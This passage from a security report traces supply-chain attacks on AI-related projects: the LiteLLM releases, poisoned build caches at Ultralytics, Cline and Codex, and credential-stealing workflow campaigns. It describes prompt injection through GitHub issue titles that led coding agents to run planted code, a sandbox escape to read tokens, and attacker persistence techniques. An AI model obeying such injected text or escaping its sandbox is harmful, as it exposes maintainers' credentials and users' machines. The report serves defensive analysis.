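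- Tests and security scans run in isolated environments, so a compromised scanner can no longer read the publishing credentials.
- The workflow that publishes releases has its own repository, separate from the one where LiteLLM tests its code.
- PyPI's Trusted Publishing replaces the stored token. PyPI checks that a request comes from LiteLLM's release workflow, then issues a token that soon expires.
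- Nobody can move a Docker release tag to a different image after publication. LiteLLM planned to extend this to GitHub's container registry.
- LiteLLM signs its container images with a tool called Cosign, so that users can check where they came from.

LiteLLM also began pinning the tools its pipeline uses, and planned to wait before adopting new versions of them.

These changes directly address the method used in March. FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the attack, because the attackers would have had to compromise the release workflow instead of just stealing a token. That was a fair judgement about March, but an attacker compromised the release workflow seven months later.

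### From an exposed key to a signed release

LiteLLM posted updates on the October attack while still investigating it, and some were wrong. One early theory, repeated in the Korean post *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), was that the attacker found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet. Jensen and Wang (2026) published the company's corrected account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, on 23 October.

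In their account, the trouble began on 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The file contained the master key to the company's LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for AI agents that write code and propose changes on GitHub. LiteLLM quickly noticed the mistake and overwrote the commit, which removed it from the branch's history but didn't disable the exposed keys. The company identified those keys as needing revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

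The master key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter the agent platform and take the GitHub token that the agents used to propose changes. Proposing changes needs only narrow permissions, like those of the email provider's morning agent. But LiteLLM had given its agents a token from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner, so the attacker could change every repository the company had. The token came from GitHub's command-line tool, and GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it didn't ask for a second factor even before sensitive changes.

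The attacker then looked for more accounts to use. They added workflows to branches of LiteLLM's internal repositories, and these sent out any secrets the company had made available to its pipelines. This is the weakness in pipeline code that Gazzillo describes. The attacker obtained GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. They also got into several other internal systems, where they mostly searched for keys to AI models.

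With several people's tokens, the attacker could disguise changes as ordinary proposals and approvals. The attacker first proposed making the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from the attacker's own repository, but this failed because LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change, which left more obvious traces in the logs.

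The release still needed approval. Normally, one authorised engineer starts a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate tokens to avoid drawing attention in the logs.

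On 21 October the pipeline built version 1.107.0 from the attacker's repository, signed it and published it. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, calls that repository a lookalike, and the published files support the description. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the release's source package with LiteLLM's public code. The package matched the main branch as of 08:50 UTC that day, apart from five edited files. Four of the edits also appear in legitimate releases, and the fifth added a line to the build settings that copied a folder of malware into the finished package. The attacker must have copied or updated the code less than three hours before publishing it.

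### The October exposure windows

PyPI offered version 1.107.0 for an hour and 44 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malicious container images were available on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry for two hours and 34 minutes, from 11:46 to 14:20. LiteLLM learned of the attack shortly before 13:00, when it was not yet 6 a.m. in California. Jensen and Wang explain that the images took longer to remove because the company had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

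The images carried the version tag 1.107.0 and three general tags, "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". Publishers move general tags to each new release, so a server that fetches "latest" when it restarts could have received the malware without anyone deciding to upgrade. Locking the tags of individual versions, as LiteLLM did after March, doesn't prevent this. The official images were safe in March because they used pinned dependencies, but in October the compromised pipeline built the images too. Customers who used LiteLLM's separate enterprise registry were not affected.

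Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October package (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use. PyPI had probably been blocking the package for more than two hours by then, but the block did not protect people whose credentials the attacker already had. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

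Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified. Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, but TeamPCP's known connection is to the March attack.

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

Pip, Python's standard installer, puts a package's files in a directory called site-packages, which all programs in the same Python environment share. By design, Python checks this directory for set-up files each time it starts, before it runs the user's program. Files ending in .pth usually list extra folders for Python to search for packages, but they can also contain a line of code for Python to run. A file called sitecustomize.py lets an administrator apply settings to every program.

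The attackers used the first feature in 1.82.8, and the October attacker used both. Singh found that the .pth file in 1.107.0 ran a credential stealer and sitecustomize.py started a background program. Every hour, that program looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and downloaded and ran code from the server. The attacker could move to a new server by editing the GitHub file, without accessing the infected machines.

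Suppose an engineer at the email provider installed 1.107.0 on a mail server to try it out, in the same Python environment as the hourly scoring program, and then forgot about it. The scoring program doesn't use LiteLLM, but the next time the server's timer starts Python to score new messages, Python runs the malware first. The attacker relies on this timer instead of adding one, so an engineer who checks the server for unfamiliar scheduled jobs will find none. Keeping environments separate limits the damage, because a program in its own Python environment would not run these files.

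Stopping LiteLLM doesn't stop the malware, because Python runs the start-up files whether or not LiteLLM is running. Using pip to install a clean version runs the malware first, because pip is itself a Python program. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* recommended deleting the malicious files first, then installing version 1.106.2, and replacing every secret that the machine could reach.

Deleting the files may not be enough either, because a background program that is already running can continue without them and steal the replacement keys.

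The March malware was even harder to remove. Snyk found that it installed a systemd service, described as system telemetry, that checked a server for new code every five minutes. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed this service, because its files were in the user's configuration directory. When Snyk examined the server, it was returning only links to YouTube, but the attackers could have replaced these with malware at any time. On a Kubernetes cluster, the backdoor could also be on the host machine, where it would remain after the container was replaced.

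Snyk therefore recommends installing a clean version in a fresh environment instead of upgrading the old one. Pip's integrity check offered no protection, because the attackers had correctly listed the start-up file as part of the package. When Snyk published its analysis, Python's maintainers had acknowledged the risk of .pth files but had not changed the feature.

### Why the new pipeline failed

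LiteLLM accepts that its hardening after March did not prevent the October attack, and addressed the failure in a post called *What we are changing after October 21*. Jensen and Wang identify three main causes: nobody revoked the exposed master key, the agent platform held an owner's token when it needed much less access, and the company had just relaxed its approval rule.

Most of the March changes protected the publishing credentials, which the October attacker didn't need to steal. Isolating the scanner made no difference, because the attacker never used it. Trusted Publishing worked as designed, since the request to PyPI came from LiteLLM's release workflow. The separate release repository helped more, because its approval rules stopped the attacker's first attempt. But it belonged to the same GitHub organisation as everything else, so the owner's token could override those rules.

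According to the later account, one stolen token could disable both the restrictions on the release repository and the rule for approving releases. These controls were therefore not independent of each other, although LiteLLM said on the day of the attack that the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls". An approval that the owner's account could not change would have been a stronger defence.

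The new pipeline made the attack harder. In March the attacker needed only a single token to publish malware, whereas in October the attacker had to change the release repository and arrange an approval. These steps gave LiteLLM more chances to notice the attack, but it did so only after the release, eleven days after the attacker took the owner's token.

### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM first locked its public registries. Once it suspected that the attacker had compromised GitHub accounts, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident was safe. It traced the tokens the attacker could have reached, but decided to revoke every token for every internal system and outside supplier anyway. This clean-up was much broader than the one in May, when the company identified specific keys and missed the crucial one.

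Later measures also covered weaknesses in the software. LiteLLM opened a private registry through which it gives customers fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before publishing them. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed LiteLLM's code and proposed further fixes. This work may prevent other attacks, but it would not have stopped the October one, which relied on stolen credentials, not a flaw in LiteLLM's code.

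The company also replaced its signing key for container images on 23 October. On 15 November it announced that it would stop using a stored key, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. Under this "keyless" method, the release workflow proves its identity each time it signs, and users check that the signature came from that workflow. For the 4 December release, users are instructed to check for the release workflow in LiteLLM's own repository, according to the instructions reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026).

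Keyless signing leaves no long-lived signing key for an attacker to steal. However, the October attacker used LiteLLM's real release workflow, so the malicious images would probably have passed this check too.

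## Poisoned build caches at Ultralytics, Cline and OpenAI Codex

A build cache stores files from one workflow run so that later runs don't have to download or build them again. If a release workflow reuses those files, an attacker who can write to the cache can leave malicious files for the next release build to use, without tampering with the release process as LiteLLM's October attacker had to. This happened to Ultralytics, which makes a computer-vision library, in December 2024, and very probably to Cline, an AI coding tool, in early 2026. In November 2026, researchers described a similar route to the official package of OpenAI's Codex but did not show that all of it worked.

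### How a cache carries files into a release

A new runner starts without a project's packages, so a workflow can spend several minutes downloading the same ones on every run. To avoid this, the workflow can save a directory to a cache at the end of a run, under a key that often combines the operating system with a hash of the project's dependency list. The next run computes the same key and unpacks the saved directory. GitHub's documentation page *cache action usage* warns that GitHub does not sign or verify the contents, and that unpacked files can change files that the workflow later executes.

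Suppose the email provider's release workflow caches the Python packages it uses to test the spam filter. The same repository has a second workflow, which checks the documentation for broken links and has no publishing token. At four in the afternoon, an attacker controls the link checker for two minutes and saves a doctored copy of the packages under the key that the release workflow will look for. The hosting service then discards the link checker's runner. At three in the morning, eleven hours after the attacker lost access, a new runner restores the doctored packages and starts the test, which runs the attacker's code in a workflow that can use the publishing token.

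The doctored packages can also last longer than one night. GitHub deletes cache entries that no run has used for more than seven days, but a nightly build keeps this one in use, so it stays until somebody deletes it, the cache key changes or the cache runs out of room. Replacing the publishing token in the meantime doesn't help, because the attacker's code can read the new token during the next build.

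GitHub keeps some caches separate. When an outsider proposes a change, called a pull request, an ordinary test run saves its files to a cache that only later runs of the same pull request can restore. But some events, such as a new issue (a public post, usually a bug report), start workflows on the repository's main branch, where all workflows share a cache. The security researcher Adnan Khan points out that any workflow on the main branch could write to this cache under any key, even if its authors had never set up caching.

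Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, but an attacker can get it deleted and replace it. GitHub limits each repository's cache to 10 gigabytes by default and deletes the least recently used entries to make room, so an attacker can fill the cache with junk until the legitimate entry disappears, then save a malicious one under its key. This became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began removing excess entries immediately instead of once every 24 hours, which let an attacker do everything in a single run (Khan, 2026, *Clinejection*). In June 2026, GitHub made the main branch's cache read-only for most workflows that outsiders can trigger (GitHub, 2026, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*).

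### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics' Python library runs YOLO models, which find objects in images. ReversingLabs put the library's downloads at almost 60 million. One of the project's workflows ran code from outsiders' pull requests on the main branch, with permission to write to the shared cache. It also inserted the outsider's branch name into a shell command, so the runner would execute a command an attacker put in the name. Ultralytics had fixed this flaw in August 2024 but reintroduced it ten days after publishing the advisory, according to Nesbitt's (2026) study of Python projects' workflows.

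The attack came seven months after Khan published a detailed description of cache poisoning with a rough demonstration. *Cacheract* (Khan, 2024) cites the attack as evidence that attackers were adopting the technique.

The attacker poisoned the cache, and Ultralytics' own release workflow restored the poisoned files when it built version 8.3.41. The finished package contained extra code that downloaded XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. The miner started when a program created a YOLO model, according to OSV's public security advisory *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024). Because the extra code entered during the build, it was in the package on PyPI but not in the public GitHub repository, and reviewing the source there would not have revealed it. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) traces the discovery to reports that the package did not match the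 source. Another user reported that the processor was running at 100 per cent.

Version 8.3.41 appeared at 20:51 UTC on 4 December and was available for about twelve hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The maintainers then released 8.3.42 as a fix, but it contained the same malicious code and was available for an hour. Safety's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Targets Ultralytics AI Library* attributes this to the attackers' continuing access to the build environment, but they may not have needed that access. If nobody had deleted the poisoned cache entry, the same workflow would have restored it again. The maintainers released a clean version, 8.3.43, later that day.

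On 7 December, the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, directly to PyPI. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that Ultralytics had adopted Trusted Publishing but had not revoked an old PyPI token that its workflow could still use. The attacker used that token. These uploads matched nothing in the source repository and lacked the signed records that Trusted Publishing had produced for the first two versions.

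PyPI concluded from those records that the first two versions had come through Ultralytics' real workflow, so the malicious code was either in the source or had entered during the build. Nesbitt says instead that the workflow uploaded those versions with a stored token. PyPI is the better authority because it received the uploads and could check how the workflow had authenticated. If PyPI is right, Trusted Publishing was working properly when it published the miner, as it was at LiteLLM in October 2026.

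PyPI advised projects not to use shared caches when they build and release packages, and to replace every long-lived credential after a compromise. With version 8.3.48, Ultralytics split its publishing workflow into stages for checking, building, publishing and sending notifications. This can keep the publishing credential away from code that runs during the build, but a poisoned cache could still alter the package in the build stage, and the publishing stage would then upload it.

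Attackers used the same method in May 2026 to publish malicious versions of two more AI packages, mistralai and guardrails-ai. In Nesbitt's account, the code from the cache read a short-lived publishing token from the runner's memory. That month, Nesbitt scanned the workflows of Python projects on GitHub and found about 15,000 repositories in which a privileged job restored a cache that a less privileged job could write to. Of these, 1,348 also used a trigger that can expose a workflow to outsiders' code. Both figures are upper limits, because the scan covered only workflow files, not protective settings elsewhere. They also predate GitHub's change in June.

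### What Khan demonstrated at Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each new issue and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The workflow copied each issue's title directly into Claude's instructions, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes this as equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access.

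Khan found the problem within days. He showed that an attacker could write an issue title that presented installing a certain package as a required step before the agent sorted the issue. Packages can contain scripts that run during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code once installation began.

The agent's workflow had few permissions. It could read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret directly exposed to it was the key to Claude. But it ran on the main branch, so it shared a cache with the workflow that published a nightly test version of Cline at about 2 a.m. UTC. Khan described how an attacker could replace the nightly build's cached packages and then wait for the next scheduled build.

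Cline's ordinary release workflow didn't use the cache, but an attacker could still use tokens stolen from the nightly build to publish an update to every user. The two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher rather than for a single extension, and the same publisher owned the nightly and ordinary extensions. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the nightly and ordinary versions of Cline's command-line program belonged to the same package.

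Khan tested the first step in a copy of the repository, using his own Claude API key, and the model ran the planted code in every attempt. He did not poison Cline's cache or take its tokens. He based his case for the remaining steps on Cline's workflow files and on Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had written and already used to demonstrate similar flaws in other projects.

He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

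### The real intrusion

Someone else had already used the flaw twelve days before Khan's article appeared. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of public GitHub activity with the help of an AI tool and recovered a deleted issue from 03:51 UTC on 28 January. The account that opened it had a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation service. The issue's title closely followed those Khan had tried in his test copy, which was public at the time, so the intruder probably got the method there. About five minutes later, the intruder closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

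Khan had been checking Cline's public build logs for signs that anyone had exploited the flaw. Several nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February had failed in a way he recognised from Cacheract. The tool alters the clean-up step of a standard action that downloads a repository's code, and if this goes wrong, the step fails without printing anything. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and one of the extension marketplaces. He told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing token.

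But it had deleted the wrong npm token. Staff had checked npm's management page for the organisation and seen no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. StepSecurity noticed that the upload came from a user account instead of the automated release process and had no provenance record.

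The new version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Apart from this and the version number, Cline found no changes to the package. The release was available for about eight hours, and the editor extensions were unaffected. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower than the headline suggests because, as with LiteLLM, one machine may account for several downloads.

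Cline fairly describes OpenClaw itself as benign, but users received an agent with full access to their systems without asking for it, and the intruder could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, partly because the same account had recently tested a repository that another company had set up for such attempts.

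The evidence that the token came from the poisoned cache is strong but circumstantial. The issue, the failed nightly builds, the anonymous message and the unauthorised release occurred in the order that Khan's attack would produce. But Bargury could not recover the script that the malicious issue led Claude to run, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened.

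Cline has since abandoned the AI triage workflows and removed caches from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. It no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works instead of relying on a management page.

### Codex, November 2026

OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent, also had a workflow that sent the text of each new public issue to Codex, which suggested labels. A copy of the workflow file, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, shows that any user could trigger it. The job could read the repository but not change it, and it had a key to OpenAI's models.

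On 11 November 2026, two researchers at the security company Depi described how an attacker might use such an issue to reach Codex's official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month (Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*). They used text in an issue to make the agent run shell commands. Codex ran these in a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to files, other processes and the network. They escaped through a debugging channel in the runner's software and read two GitHub tokens from the runner's memory. OpenAI had kept those tokens out of the agent's environment, but the program that managed the run still needed them.

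According to Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, the tokens would have let an attacker prepare a poisoned cache entry for a more privileged workflow that tested Codex. With that workflow's permissions, the attacker could create a fake release. If a maintainer deleted the release, this would start another workflow that the attacker had prepared, which could publish to npm through Trusted Publishing.

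Worty and Madder write that the flaw let them "gain control over the publishing pipeline" for the official package. Antipov describes a narrower demonstration. Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment, but did not show that it could release a malicious version of Codex. It also tested the sandbox escape with a setting that lets the agent write to its working directory, while OpenAI's public workflow used a read-only setting.

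Another reason for doubt is that GitHub no longer lets a workflow triggered by a new issue write to the main branch's cache. After 26 June, the labelling workflow should not have been able to save the poisoned entry, so the attacker would have needed another way into the cache. The escape and the token theft show that a sandbox does not necessarily protect secrets elsewhere on the same runner, but the route from those tokens to a malicious release remains unproven.

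Depi reported its findings to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports. OpenAI replaced the agent in the workflow with a direct call to a language model that has no tools for running commands. An attacker may still be able to trick the model into suggesting the wrong label, but can no longer use it to run code on the machine. The initial reward was $1,000, and OpenAI was still considering the final amount in mid-November. Antipov found no evidence that anyone had infected the official package.

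### Which boundary would have stopped each attack

| | Ultralytics | Cline | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | An outsider's pull request | The title of a public issue, read by an AI agent | The text of a public issue, read by an AI agent |
| What happened | Real attack through the cache, then with an old token | Real intrusion, probably through the cache, then with a stolen token | Partial demonstration by researchers |
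| Time from intrusion to first malicious release | Less than a day | 20 days | No malicious release |
| Changes afterwards | Separate publishing stages | No AI triage, and no cache in publishing workflows | A model without tools for running commands |

The poisoned files probably accounted for only a few days of the delay at Cline, because the nightly build ran every day and the suspicious failures began on 31 January. The intruder seems to have held the token for most of the 20 days. By the time Cline removed the vulnerable workflow on 9 February, it was probably too late for deleting the cache to help.

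Building without a cache would have blocked the first malicious releases at Ultralytics and the suspected token theft at Cline, however the attacker reached the cache. It adds a few minutes to each build, which Khan considers worthwhile for a release that users can trust. But avoiding caches only in official releases is not enough. Cline's official release workflow already built without one, and the intruder probably went through the nightly build instead. In the Codex proposal, the poisoned files would have entered a test workflow. The rule should cover any workflow that can publish a package, change the repository or start another workflow with those permissions.

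Separate caches for release builds offer similar protection if the hosting service enforces the separation. Renaming the keys is not enough. Willison (2026) attributes Cline's exposure to the triage and nightly workflows using the same key, but an attacker who controlled the triage workflow could have written under the nightly build's key even if the two keys had been different. GitHub now lets engineers limit cache access for individual workflows and jobs. An attacker can still poison a separate cache by taking control of a workflow that can write to it.

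Keeping secrets out of runs that read public text would have helped less than one might expect, because neither the Cline nor the Codex workflow gave its agent a publishing token. At Cline, access to the shared cache was enough without one. Vaughan (2026) describes a stricter rule, the Agents Rule of Two, under which an AI workflow should never combine untrusted input, sensitive credentials and tools that can change things. Cline's workflow combined all three, but the rule is useful here only if sensitive credentials include permission to write to a shared cache and any token in the runner's memory. OpenAI's fix removed the tools, which is easier to verify than keeping every secret out of reach.

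Relying on the agent to recognise malicious issues is much weaker. In another post, Vaughan (2026) summarises a benchmark that tested three coding agents on 696 versions of malicious issues in 4,176 runs. The attack got past every safeguard in 66.5 per cent of the runs. The language model's refusals stopped all the remaining attacks, and the safeguards in the software around it stopped none. The agents used models from earlier in 2026, so newer ones may refuse more often. However, an attacker can open as many issues as GitHub allows and needs only one to work.

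None of these boundaries would have stopped the later uploads at Ultralytics or the February release at Cline once the attackers had the tokens. Ultralytics had already released a clean version and Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow, but each had left a working token in place, as LiteLLM did with its master key.

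## Planted workflows and attacker-controlled runners

An attacker can use a stolen token to set up access that lasts after the token is revoked. They can add a workflow to the victim's repository and set it to run on an ordinary event, such as a developer pushing a change, or they can take control of a machine that accepts build jobs. Changing a password removes neither the workflow nor the attacker's control of the machine, because neither depends on the password.

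Suppose an attacker has the GitHub token of an engineer at the email provider for one minute. The attacker adds a workflow that looks like a security check, runs on every push (an upload of changes to the repository) and sends the publishing token to an outside server. The next day the engineers discover the theft, change the affected engineer's password, revoke the GitHub token and replace the publishing token. But the workflow refers to the publishing token by name, and GitHub fills in the current value on each run, so the next push sends the attacker the new token, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake.

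Deleting the malicious workflow file from the main branch may not stop it from running. GitHub has traditionally used the copy of the workflow file in the commit that triggered the run (GitHub, 2026). Any branch that a developer created from the main branch while the file was there has its own copy, and a push to that branch can run it.

An organisation can connect its own build machines to GitHub, called self-hosted runners, instead of using the disposable runners that GitHub supplies. DevClass notes that a self-hosted runner may carry out many jobs without a clean start in between, so a program left behind by one job can still be running during the next. The runner identifies itself to GitHub with a credential stored on the machine, and changing a developer's password doesn't affect that credential.

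### How a typo fix exposed PyTorch and TensorFlow

Machine-learning projects often use self-hosted runners because their builds and tests need a lot of computing power. In 2023 Adnan Khan found that he could take over a self-hosted runner belonging to GitHub, which paid him $20,000 for the finding. The runner gave him access to internal systems and secrets. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023), he writes that an attacker could very likely have used this access to put malicious code in the images GitHub uses to create its hosted runners.

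Khan and John Stawinski, a colleague at the security company Praetorian, found the same weakness in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning frameworks. They published both cases in January 2024, after reporting them to the projects.

The faulty setting required a maintainer to approve workflow runs for a first-time contributor's pull request, but not for later ones. Willison (2024) describes how the researchers became contributors to PyTorch by getting a typo fix accepted. Their next pull request could then run code on PyTorch's own machines without anyone reviewing it. The setting was a poor test of trust, because a reviewer who approves a spelling correction learns nothing about what the same person will submit next.

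The researchers could have stolen secrets from PyTorch and uploaded malicious PyTorch releases to GitHub, according to Techzine's *Critical supply chain attack possible via PyTorch*. The Hacker News (2024) reported that an attacker could have published malicious TensorFlow releases on GitHub and PyPI, run commands on the project's self-hosted runner and taken a token belonging to its build account.

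The access could also have lasted because, according to SecurityWeek, a self-hosted runner set up with GitHub's default steps stays in place between jobs. *Web3's Achilles' Heel* (Khan, 2024), which covers the same flaw at a blockchain project, describes the researchers' usual way of staying on such a machine, called "runner-on-runner". Their first job installs a second runner program, connected to a repository they control. The original program continues with the project's builds while the second accepts the researchers' jobs. Closing the pull request doesn't remove the second program. Neither does changing every maintainer's password, because the program belongs to a different GitHub account.

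TensorFlow's maintainers responded by requiring approval for every pull request from outside the project, including those from previous contributors. They also made the workflow's GitHub token read-only on self-hosted runners (CyberMaterial, 2024). The researchers recommended a similar approval setting to PyTorch. These changes block the typo-fix route as long as reviewers read the code before approving it. They don't remove anyone already on a machine, and they don't apply to an attacker with a maintainer's token, who doesn't need to submit a pull request as an outsider. Using a new machine for each job would deal with both the leftover program and the second runner.

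### Shai-Hulud, November 2025

The November 2025 version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm, registered victims' machines as self-hosted runners. Khan and Stawinski had needed a machine that already accepted build jobs, but the worm could make a developer's infected laptop accept them. The attackers could then send the laptop jobs through GitHub. Uninstalling the infected package would not cancel the registration or stop the runner program.

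The worm spread by using its victims' permission to publish packages. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* reports that it downloaded up to 100 packages that a victim maintained, added its own code, raised the version numbers and republished them. Anyone who installed one of those packages could become the next victim. The worm also posted stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could copy them.

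GitHub, which owns npm, responded by continuing to detect and remove malware and by speeding up the rollout of Trusted Publishing. Removing infected packages means fewer new victims, and Trusted Publishing leaves fewer stored tokens for a worm to use. But neither cleans a machine that the worm has already registered as a runner.

Kroll reports that the worm tried to delete the user's files if it could not log in to GitHub or obtain the tokens it needed. An engineer cleaning an infected machine might therefore have triggered the deletion by revoking the tokens while the worm could still run.

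### The workflows planted in October 2026

In a campaign that researchers call GhostAction and first saw in September 2025, attackers use other people's GitHub accounts to plant a credential-stealing workflow. On 7 October 2026 they began doing this on a much larger scale. Within two days, the security company Socket had found more than 500 accounts that had committed the workflow to tens of thousands of repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026).

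The attackers probably got the accounts' tokens from leaked collections or from infostealers, malware that copies saved credentials from personal computers. They read each repository's existing workflows to learn the names of its secrets. They then added a workflow under the account owner's name and presented it as a security audit. It ran on a push to any branch and sent the named secrets to the attackers' server, much as in the email provider's example. It also searched the repository's current files and full history for keys to cloud and AI services, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A key that a developer committed by mistake and deleted years ago is still in that history and may still work.

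One of the compromised accounts belonged to Henry Wu, the original author of Uber's athenadriver project. The attackers used it to add the workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes, or about one every three seconds, so each repository took little effort. Poireault (2026) notes in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* that some had been inactive for a decade, so the attackers were evidently taking every repository they could reach.

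Many victims were slow to remove the workflow. Zorz (2026) reports in *Check your GitHub repos* that in November a different group injected its own code into GhostAction's workflow files in more than 100 repositories, so those files must have survived for about a month. The 2025 campaign had a similar sequel on 9 September, when GitGuardian saw about 500 new malicious commits, mostly in repositories that the attackers had already compromised. Only 14 repositories were new.

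### Two campaigns that erased their workflow runs

The November group's campaign, which the security company Aikido named wfx-loot, began on the 10th. The attackers first opened a harmless-looking pull request to check whether a stolen token could write to a repository. If the permissions allowed it, they pushed a script that stole secrets, reversed the change and deleted the record of the run, usually within a minute. A missing number in the repository's list of runs was often the only trace. Looking for planted workflows to delete would achieve little here, because the attackers had already removed them.

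The attackers kept their access through the victims' cloud accounts. The script created long-lived AWS keys and changed the permissions of an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it. On Microsoft's Azure, it added a credential that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in. Zorz warns that replacing every secret leaves both the changed role and the Azure credential in place, so an engineer has to find and remove each separately.

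Some of the stolen tokens were also easy to overlook. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* traced 173 of the pull requests to tokens that GitHub had issued to an app run by Fly.io, a hosting company, so the app could act on behalf of its users. StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. Revoking only the tokens that developers had created themselves would have left these in place.

The other campaign, Gheist, had been running since 15 September. McCarthy and Ramati (*Gheist*, 2026) recovered more than 13,500 branches that the attackers had planted from over 850 accounts. Each branch contained a workflow that printed the repository's secrets in its log, encoded so that GitHub's automatic masking didn't recognise them. The attackers' tool downloaded the log through GitHub and deleted the run seconds later. The data never went to the attackers' own servers, so blocking suspicious addresses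 would not have stopped the theft.

In October the operators added a job for self-hosted runners. The job searched the machine's disk and running programs for credentials, including keys to AI services, and tried to reach the host machine from inside a container. It also tried to find the credential that identifies the runner to GitHub, but a bug made it look for the wrong file.

McCarthy and Ramati traced some of Gheist's tokens to earlier supply-chain attacks, such as the Trivy compromise in March, which also exposed LiteLLM's publishing token. The traced tokens had therefore gone unrevoked for about six months.

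### Reconciling the counts

| Campaign | Period | Counted by | Accounts | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction | September 2025 | GitGuardian | 327 | 817 |
| GhostAction | 31 August to 30 September 2026 | GitGuardian | 373 | 772 public ones |
| GhostAction | 8 October 2026 | StepSecurity | 2 | 345 |
| GhostAction | 7 to 9 October 2026 | Socket | More than 500 | Tens of thousands |
| wfx-loot | From 10 November 2026 | Aikido | 4,837 | 61,764 probed |

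The GhostAction figures are compatible because they cover different periods and different accounts. GitGuardian's September count ended a week before the large October wave. StepSecurity's 345 repositories came from only two accounts, belonging to Wu and to Takashi Kitao, who wrote the game engine pyxel. The "hundreds" in the headline of Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) fits the count from those two accounts better than Socket's own wider count, and the headline was probably written before the full scale was clear.

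Press reports made the campaigns harder to tell apart. Poireault's article appeared on 9 November, a month after the events it describes and a day before wfx-loot began. It gives Socket's total of tens of thousands under a subheading about two accounts, so readers could infer that those two accounts were responsible for the whole total.

Aikido counted 61,764 repositories that received the test pull request, not repositories that lost secrets. The malware ran in at least 1,835 of them, or about 3 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Zorz writes that the attackers pushed the stealer into tens of thousands of repositories, but StepSecurity, which examined more than 100 of the malicious commits, says thousands. StepSecurity's version is more convincing because it separates the test from the theft. The 1,835 is a minimum, since the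 attackers deleted their runs and outside researchers can't see private repositories.

Adding Socket's total to Aikido's would count some victims twice. Accounts that GhostAction had hit were significantly more likely to appear in wfx-loot, although Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI projects affected. Poireault names two, pyllama and chatllama, both from Wu's account. The real number is probably much higher, because the attackers went through every repository a token could open, whatever its subject. By 9 October, Socket had seen no malicious releases on PyPI or Rust's package registry. In November, though, projects' automatic publishing put the wfx-loot script into a PHP package, neuronai-studio, and a Go module. Go never runs the file that contained the script, but Aikido advises treating any machine that installed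 or opened the PHP package as compromised.

### What GitHub changed in 2026

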